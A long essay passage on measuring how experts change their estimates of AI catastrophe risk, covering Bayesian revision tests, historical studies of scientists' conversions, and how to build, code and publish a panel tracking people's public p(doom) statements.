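Carlsmith doubled his estimate because he came to think it implied too much confidence in a good outcome, not because of a new model or argument. The first of his six steps gave a 65% chance that advanced, strategically capable AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. Dividing his original 5% estimate by 65% gives a little under 8%, so he had implied about 92% confidence that things would be all right if such systems became possible. When he pictured himself facing machines that outstripped people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that confidence implied. He allows that he may also have picked up some worrying evidence in between, but his preferred summary is that he was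 "just wrong". A researcher who looked for the event that doubled his estimate would find plenty of AI news from that period and could attribute the change to any of it.

Carlsmith then asked what he had committed himself to by giving his old estimate. The possible changes to an estimate, weighted by how likely each is, should average zero. This corrects the common and nearly right rule that if you can predict which way your next piece of evidence will move you, you should move now. His example was a then-hypothetical GPT-6. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and that you would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42%. You then have an 80% chance of going up by eight points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so the average change is zero even though you can predict the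 likely direction.

A person breaks the rule by giving a number today that leaves out how they already expect to feel later. If someone says 18% now, knowing that the model will probably be scary smart, and jumps to 50% when it is, they could have made most of that change in advance. Carlsmith thinks this happened to him when language models improved about as fast as he expected and his gut still reacted. The rule also limits how far anyone can expect to move. The chance a person gives to their estimate growing x-fold should never be more than one in x. In 2021, Carlsmith should have given less than a 50% chance to his estimate rising from 5% to just over 10%, so the rise is only weak evidence that he broke the rule. A sceptic at 0.1% should give at most a 1% chance to later saying 10%.

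A steady rise is not suspicious in itself. Katja Grace suggested an example to him. You are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you expect a sign after one mile saying so. If there is one, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is now 8%, and most likely there will be no sign and your risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably go well can reasonably grow more worried for years as AGI gets nearer, and then much less worried if it does go well. But in the boat, the missing sign alone could not justify going from 8% to 50%.

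### Testing whether someone changes their mind too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned the same requirement into a test that can be run on a series of estimates. For a yes-or-no question, they define two quantities:

movement = the sum of (each estimate − the previous estimate)²

uncertainty reduction = first estimate × (1 − first estimate) − last estimate × (1 − last estimate)

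If a person revises their beliefs correctly, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. If p is the estimate before some news and q is the estimate after it, a sound reasoner's q must average out to p. Average movement, the average of (q − p)², therefore equals the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²), which also equals the average of q² minus p². In the GPT-6 example, average movement is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. Uncertainty falls from 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436 to an average of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218, a difference of 0.0256.

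People should move a lot only if they are becoming less uncertain. Someone at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so 0.16 is also the most total movement they should expect, however long the question stays open. Each move from 20% to 30% or back adds 0.01, so sixteen such moves would add up to 0.16 and leave them at 20%, as uncertain as when they started.

The equality holds only on average. When Carlsmith moved from 5% to 10%, the movement was 0.0025, while his uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.09. This one revision shows nothing about how well he reasons, because the test needs many revisions. Public statements also add two kinds of false movement.

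The first is noise. If each stated number differs from a steady belief by a random error with a standard deviation of five points, each new statement adds 0.005 (2 × 0.05²) to the average movement. A person who always believed 10% has a lifetime allowance of 0.09, which noise alone would use up after 19 statements. Such errors are fairly common even among careful people. In the LessWrong discussion of April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers again, decided he was close to Lifland, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

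A change in the question distorts the test more. Suppose someone always gives AI takeover 20% and extinction 5%, and interviewers alternate between the two questions. Each switch adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the measured movement. After eight switches the total is 0.18, more than the 0.16 that a belief of 20% allows. The raw numbers would therefore suggest that this person's beliefs move too much, though they have never changed their mind. This is a second reason, besides measuring the change itself, to compare only answers to the same question. The test also errs in the other direction. A speaker who repeats a remembered 10% for a decade passes, because they show no movement and no uncertainty reduction.

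The test can't be applied directly to the Kokotajlo series, because it consists of medians, and a sound reasoner's median can drift predictably. Suppose somebody thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, with even odds of it arriving within five years. If a year passes without AGI and they learn nothing else, they should still give even odds of it arriving within five years, so their median date moves a year later. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five in January 2026, so in principle the passing of time could explain the whole delay. The timing suggests it doesn't, because he held 2027 for two years and then moved his median by three and a half years within twelve months, giving reasons.

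Converting the medians into probabilities for a fixed date makes them testable, though it takes some guesswork. He presumably gave AGI before 2028 at least a 50% chance in January 2025, and clearly a lower one a year later. If his probability fell from 50% to 20% and then returned to 50% in November 2026, near the middle of the authors' range, the movement (the sum of the squared changes) would be 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, with no reduction in uncertainty. That is nearly three quarters of the 0.25 total movement that someone starting at 50% should expect before the question is settled.

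Whether the return was reasonable depends on how surprising the news was, because very unlikely news can justify a big revision. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%.

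Mowshowitz thought that many of November's revisions looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. This extends Carlsmith's complaint to a group of people, who should have changed their views before METR reported if they could have guessed what it would find. By contrast, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people were updating too quickly, though he had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings. He argued that METR's evidence concerned the automation of AI research, and that people who doubted automated research would lead to superintelligence had no reason to change their minds about that step.

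The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different probabilities. A person could have been too slow to expect automated AI research and too quick to infer superintelligence from it. A single AGI median that moved from 2030 back towards 2027 would combine the two mistakes.

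## Building the panel and what it can estimate

Lifland could reconstruct his forecasts largely because he had made them himself. An outsider who wants similar records for a few hundred people has to work out from what they published who changed their mind, and when. Historians of science have done this since the 1970s to test the physicist Max Planck's claim that new ideas seldom convert their opponents, who instead die while a new generation grows up with the idea. This amounts to saying that scientific opinion shifts mostly through composition change, so testing it requires following individuals.

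### Dating conversions from old publications

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in the journal *Science* by looking at which British scientists accepted evolution. The case suits the method because everyone has the same starting date, the publication of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and because accepting evolution is close to a yes-or-no matter. The scientists who rejected the theory were about ten years older, on average, than those who accepted it. Later writers cite this both as confirming Planck and as evidence against him, because age was only a minor factor in who accepted. Two groups can differ in average age and still overlap a great deal. Hektoen International, an online journal of medical humanities, describes research that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age made no difference.

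A study like this can only record opinions that people wrote down. A naturalist who was persuaded in 1863 but never published on the subject either drops out of the data or counts as unconvinced, depending on the coder's rule.

*Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) later applied the approach to economic historians, to examine who had taken up cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Diamond drew on the Economic History Association's 1977 directory of members, stopped at the 117th person for "no special reason", and classified each one as a cliometrician or not. Year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance in this classification. He offered the coded list to any reader who asked for it. But he classified each person only once, so the study can't distinguish people who converted to cliometrics from those who never held another view,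 as may be true of young cliometricians who learned the method as students.

He also attempted a test with marginal utility theory, which economists took up from 1871, but judged the test to be "of questionable value". He had trouble determining the year in which each person accepted the theory. The sample was small, and its members were aged four to 34 in 1871. It also came from the economist George Stigler's list of people who had accepted the theory. Such a list can show how quickly those people accepted it, but it leaves out everyone who never did.

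Peter Messeri's 1988 study of when geologists accepted plate tectonics is clearer evidence against Planck's principle. As *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* summarises it, the theory won wide acceptance without generational turnover, and older geologists adopted it more eagerly than younger ones. The suggested reason is that they had more secure jobs and could risk an unorthodox view. If so, some younger geologists may have been persuaded just as early but waited to say so, and a coder dating beliefs from publications would have recorded when they felt safe to publish. The same article notes that in literary fiction, author turnover seems to explain more of the change than individual authors changing. A compiler therefore can't assume that either turnover or individual change explains more of the shift in beliefs about AI.

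The closest precedent for tracking opinion over many years comes from research on the Federal Reserve. Klodiana Istrefi, an economist at the Bank of France, used newspaper coverage and the reports of professional Fed watchers to class members of the Federal Open Market Committee as hawks, who worry more about inflation, or doves, who worry more about unemployment. She started with everyone who served on the committee from 1960 to 2015, about 130 people, so nobody had to be outspoken to be included. She found a good match between the labels and other evidence of members' preferences, such as their dissenting votes. With Michael Bordo, she reported that about 70% of members kept the same label throughout, while the rest switched sides or remained unclassified.

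Keeping an "unknown" category for quiet people is better than guessing their views. But the labels describe how the press saw a member, and a journalist who has called someone a hawk for ten years may be slow to notice a change, much as reporters kept repeating Hinton's 10 to 20%. Istrefi could check her labels against votes, but there is no equivalent of a vote for checking p(doom) estimates.

These studies all reduced opinion to a couple of categories, and a panel on AI risk should probably do the same alongside its numbers. "Thinks extinction from AI is a serious possibility", "thinks it isn't" and "can't tell" would cover many people who have never given a percentage. The categories would miss some changes that the numbers would show, such as a move from 10% to 30%. Hull defended this kind of compromise in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*. He argued that scientists count citations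 to measure a paper's influence although they know the measure is crude, and that people who study science should be willing to use measures that are "not good enough by half", because better ones develop that way.

### Choosing whom to follow

The people in the panel should come from a list that someone else drew up at the start of the period for another purpose, such as a list of authors at a leading AI conference in 2016. Hundreds of well-known people signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories work as a panel for following people forward from that date, as long as the results are about signatories. Using them to look back would be badly misleading, because the list has the same problem as Stigler's. People who had become less worried since 2016 would have had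 little reason to sign, so most signatories whose views had changed would have become more worried.

A conference list avoids this but yields few trajectories. In the University College London survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk, unprompted, as their biggest worry about AI. If a similar share discuss it in public, a random sample of 500 authors would contain about 15 people with anything to code. A list of 100 prominent figures would give far more material, but those people should not be treated as representative. Hull described the same bias in the history of science, where the account changes when historians look beyond the "great men". In Adrian Desmond's history of Victorian anatomy, for instance, the French naturalist Geoffroy's influence looks different from ordinary medical schools than from Darwin's circle. It is therefore sensible to follow both groups and analyze them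 separately.

### Searching, and writing down what isn't there

Famous people leave more statements, and compilers also search harder for them. If a researcher spends a day on Hinton and ten minutes on an obscure professor, the professor may seem silent only because the search was short. The researcher should run the same searches on the same sites, with the same time limit, for everyone on the list, and keep a log of them. For each statement, the researcher saves a copy of the source and records the exact words, the date, the question and the audience.

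A blank can mean several things, and the log should say which:

- the search found nothing by this person on any subject in that year;
- the person wrote about AI that year but did not mention catastrophe;
- the person discussed the danger but gave no number;
- somebody asked for a number and the person declined.

Even then, silence is hard to interpret. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), reports that when a star in a life sciences field died early, the number of articles in the field by the star's collaborators fell, while the number by outsiders rose markedly. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leadership while the star was alive. Someone coding opinions from publications would have dated the outsiders' dissent to the year of the death, though some may have disagreed for a decade. A young safety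 researcher who doubts the views of the field's funders could be in the same position.

### Coding the statements

Two people should code every statement independently and, where the text allows it, without seeing the speaker's name or the date. A coder who knows a remark is Hinton's will be inclined to read 10 to 20% into a vague phrase, and one who has just entered someone's 2022 figure may unconsciously make the 2024 figure agree with it.

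The usual measure of agreement between coders, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when changes of mind are rare. Suppose two coders each decide that 10% of people changed their view, and they agree on 90% of cases. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, which is mediocre. Out of every 100 people, each coder marks ten as having changed, but the two agree on only five of those.

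### What language models can do

Reading several hundred people's posts and podcast transcripts by hand would take months, and most pages would contain nothing useful. Language models can do the first pass. For his survey of AI experts, Field transcribed 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted, had Claude extract the main objections to arguments about AI risk, and turned the top nine into survey statements. Missing an objection in one interview would matter little there, because a common objection would turn up in others. Errors matter more in a panel, where one missed or misread statement may be half of the evidence on how a person's beliefs changed.

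Most published accuracy figures are for an easier task, sorting text into given categories. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labeling tweets and news articles, judged against trained annotators' labels. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a researcher would still have to measure accuracy on these documents because they pose their own difficulties.

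jessicata's lists contain good examples. In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote "Five whole years? Wow, that's a lot of time", about how long humanity had left, and added that this was out of line with industry estimates. He later said he was partly joking, as jessicata notes, and his follow-up suggested he wasn't confident that superintelligence was even five years away. A model that saw only the post could code it as a forecast. The same list includes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. jessicata marked it false on the grounds that counting lines is not a relevant measure. A reader thought Amodei might well have meant lines, but after checking the transcript concluded that his meaning was unclear. Reading the statement more accurately would not settle how to code it.

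A small error rate also distorts a panel more than a survey of current opinion. Suppose a model codes 95% of statements correctly, and the panel has two statements from each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom really changed their minds. About 9.75% of the pairs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95²). Among the 900 people who didn't change, about 88 will appear to have changed, so nearly half of the 188 or so changes in the dataset will be mistakes. To catch these mistakes, people can check both statements in every pair that shows a change, which means reading about 376 statements instead of 2,000.

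Missed statements are harder to catch because there is nothing to check. One way to estimate how many there are comes from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the model finds 80 statements in a batch of transcripts, a person finds 60 in the same batch, and 48 are on both lists. The person found 48 of the model's 80, or 60%. If the person found 60% of all statements, there are about 100, and the model missed about 20. The true total is probably higher, because both will tend to find the obvious statements and miss the indirect ones.

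### Asking people to correct their own record

Before publishing, the researcher should send each person their entries. Similar corrections already happen informally. Under jessicata's 2025 list, the forum user Testingthewaters replied to an entry about a new line of AI research that the prediction had not yet expired. The reply added an exact deadline of 1 February 2026 and a probability of about 75%, both missing from the entry. Another reader suggested a bot that people could tag on social media to add a forecast to a database, which would at least make some speakers state their forecasts carefully.

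Corrections from the people quoted should go in a separate column with their own date. A person who says in 2026 that their 2021 estimate was about takeover, not extinction, may be right, but they are relying on memory. Some will also want to remove an embarrassing forecast. If they made the forecast in public and the quotation is accurate, it should stay, with their comment beside it.

### A model of what people believe and when they speak

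With several hundred statements coded, a statistical model can try to estimate the beliefs behind them. It is easier to work with log-odds than with percentages. The log-odds of a probability p is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, going from 10% to 20% and going from 80% to 90% are both rises of 0.81, since each multiplies the odds by 2.25. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so an adjustment can't push someone's estimate below 0% or above 100%.

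For person i in month t, the model has three parts:

b(i,t) = b(i,t−1) + d(i,t)

y = b(i,t) + q + a + e

log-odds of speaking = s(i) + β × b(i,t) + γ × (any rise in d) + δ × (any fall in d)

In the first line, b is the person's belief, and d is how much it has drifted since last month. The second line is the earlier sum for a single statement, with terms the model can now estimate from many people. In it, y is the stated estimate, q is an offset for the question, a is an offset for the audience, and e is noise. In the third line, s is how talkative the person is in general, β measures how much more often worried people speak, and γ and δ measure how much a recent rise or fall prompts someone to speak.

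Writing the model down is the easy part. What matters is which of these quantities the data can determine.

When one person answers two questions in the same month, their belief is the same for both, so the difference between their answers gives the question offset. In 2021 Rohin Shah gave 5% overall and 10% if longtermists did nothing, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds. With pairs like this from enough people, the model can estimate the typical gap and how much it varies between people. That variation will be large, judging by how differently Christiano's and Wildeford's figures were spread, so the model should give each person their own offsets, with wide uncertainty for anyone who has answered only one question.

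Audience offsets can be estimated in the same way when one person answers the same question for two audiences at about the same time, but this only gives the difference between the audiences. Adding the same amount to every belief and subtracting it from every audience offset fits the statements equally well, so the model can't detect whether everyone understates their number by that amount in public. Some private answers are needed to set the zero point for the offsets. For the same reason, the model can't determine whether September 2026 made people more worried or only more willing to say so.

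To tell drift from noise, one can compare statements made close together with statements made far apart. If drift is independent from month to month, the variance of the difference between two statements t months apart is

t × (monthly drift variance) + 2 × (noise variance)

Suppose this comes to 0.10 for answers a month apart and 0.34 for answers 25 months apart. The extra 24 months of drift account for the difference of 0.24, so the monthly drift variance is 0.01. Subtracting one month of drift from 0.10 leaves 0.09 for the noise in two answers, so the noise variance is 0.045 per answer. At a belief of 10%, one standard deviation of noise is about two percentage points. The assumption fails for people who recite a remembered number, as Shah did.

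The speaking equation is difficult to estimate because the data can't determine γ and δ, for the same reason that inverse weighting falls short. The analyst can try a range of values for γ and δ or ask some of the silent people directly.

Researchers can ask a random sample of the people who stayed silent instead of all of them. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the 16 who spoke had risen by five points on average, while the true average change was zero. Of the 84 who stayed silent, four had risen by 20 points, eight had fallen by 20 and 72 hadn't changed. If a researcher picked 21 of them at random and all replied, the expected result would be one riser, two fallers and 18 unchanged, an average of about −0.95. The estimate for the whole group would then be 0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × (−0.95), or about zero. Actual samples would vary by chance, but the estimate would usually be within about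 two and a half points of zero. That is much better than the five-point error from using only the people who spoke, and it takes only 21 emails. However, some people probably wouldn't reply, since those who have stopped caring about a subject tend not to answer emails about it.

### What such a panel could establish

For people who write often about the same question, the panel could show the direction of a substantial change. With the noise in the example above, the difference between two single statements has a standard deviation of about 0.30 in log-odds. Someone who goes from 10% to 20% has moved 0.81 and has almost certainly changed their stated view. Someone who goes from 10% to 13% has moved 0.30, which is about as likely to be noise as a real change. More statements from the same person, where they exist, would reduce this uncertainty.

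The panel could also date large revisions that people announce, as Carlsmith did, although the announcement gives only the latest possible date for the change. Some changes may have no single date. Hull describes how the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan gave up nearly every basic belief that he had designed his fruit-fly experiments to support. Morgan reported no moment of conversion and changed one belief after another as the results forced him to, so any single month recorded for his change of mind would be made up.

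Group averages can't be estimated from public statements without outside data. Suppose 15 of the 500 conference authors speak, and their estimates average 30%. The average for all 500 would be 0.9% if the other 485 privately think the risk is zero, and 97.9% if they all think doom is certain. Neither extreme is plausible, but only assumptions or surveys can narrow the range, and the estimate would then depend mostly on those rather than on the public statements. The same problem affects estimates of the share of people who changed their minds, and of differences between groups, such as company employees and academics, if one group is more willing to talk.

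### Panels that ask people directly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids most of these problems by asking the same people the same questions at dates the Forecasting Research Institute sets. Members can still skip a round or leave, but the institute knows who was asked. The panel also includes questions that will soon have definite answers. According to a summary of its results that jessicata quotes, experts forecast that AI will use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from 1%, and that the share of work hours done with AI's help will rise from 2% to 18%. In 2030 the institute can check whether people who revised these forecasts moved in the right direction, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction.

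The panel doesn't publish individuals' names with their answers. It could help a panel built from public statements most by asking members for permission to compare their confidential answers with what they say in public. Even 50 volunteers would give a first estimate of the audience offset, though people who adjust their numbers a lot for an audience might be the least likely to volunteer.

A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured the effect of a single event, a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, audience members chose one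 of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people present, 129 answered before, 113 answered after, and 89 answered both times. Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimates, but 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average shift |
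|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Matching lets us estimate how much of this change could be noise. If some people pick a different range just because they are answering again, about as many should go up as down. Six went down, so noise probably accounts for no more than about 12 of the 35 changes. Matching also lets us check whether the 40 people who answered only the first survey could cancel the average rise among the 89. Their answers would have had to fall by about 14 points each, which seems unlikely after that talk.

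Social pressure is a more serious worry, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as evidence of real updating. But someone swayed by the mood in the room would probably feel more confident too. The second survey came at the end of the evening, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted a week. People who go to a talk with that title are also not typical, since their median estimate was already around 50% beforehand.

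In the table, newcomers moved most and self-described experts barely moved, though there were only ten experts. The newcomers have no public record, while the people with the longest records are mostly experts. If this pattern holds more widely, a panel built from the public statements of prominent voices would miss most of the changes of mind that arguments about AI risk produce. The study's polling was anonymous and people's answers could still be matched, so linking a person's answers doesn't require their name.

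### What a published tracker would change

Once people know that someone is keeping a record, some will tailor their statements to it. Guive Assadi opened a 2025 forecast with the words "In order to get credit (or blame) for this prediction", and then put the chance of US unemployment staying above 10% for any six months in the next five years at under 30%. This effect is good because Assadi gave a checkable event, a period and an upper bound on its probability. One reader of the same list proposed a scraper that would score each commentator's accuracy and rank them with an Elo rating, as in chess, based on predictions where they disagreed with others. That ranking would have worse effects. It would reward people for picking disagreements they expect to win and encourage them to say nothing about questions that are hard to score, which include nearly all questions about catastrophe.

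A tracker that displays changes would also make it more noticeable when people change their minds. Some people would repeat their last figure to avoid a headline, and the panel would then record stability that it had helped create. Judging by the Federal Reserve transcripts, some would prepare better and some would conform more. A research team could measure the effect by publishing the records of a random half of the people on its list and withholding the rest for a year. If the people whose records were published then gave fewer numbers than the others, or changed them less often, the tracker would have caused the difference.

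Being listed by name has downsides for the people in the panel. Field observes that online debate about AI risk has started to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults, and a public row of numbers makes it easier to sort people into camps. The Harvard respondents volunteered and stayed anonymous, which Kestin and Soares gave as the reason their survey did not count as human-subjects research. Neither condition holds for people in a named tracker. Chief executives who give interviews can reasonably expect others to compare their statements, but a graduate student who left a forum comment in 2019 had no such expectation. Nobody should link a pseudonymous account to a real name to get a longer trajectory.

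The published panel should report silence only in totals, because a row showing that a named professor has said nothing about extinction since 2021 reads like an accusation. Publishing the model's estimate of a person's audience offset would be worse, because it amounts to a claim about how far their public statements depart from their beliefs, often based on two or three remarks. The team can publish typical offsets for large groups, but for individuals it should publish only the quotations, the dates and whatever the person wants to add.
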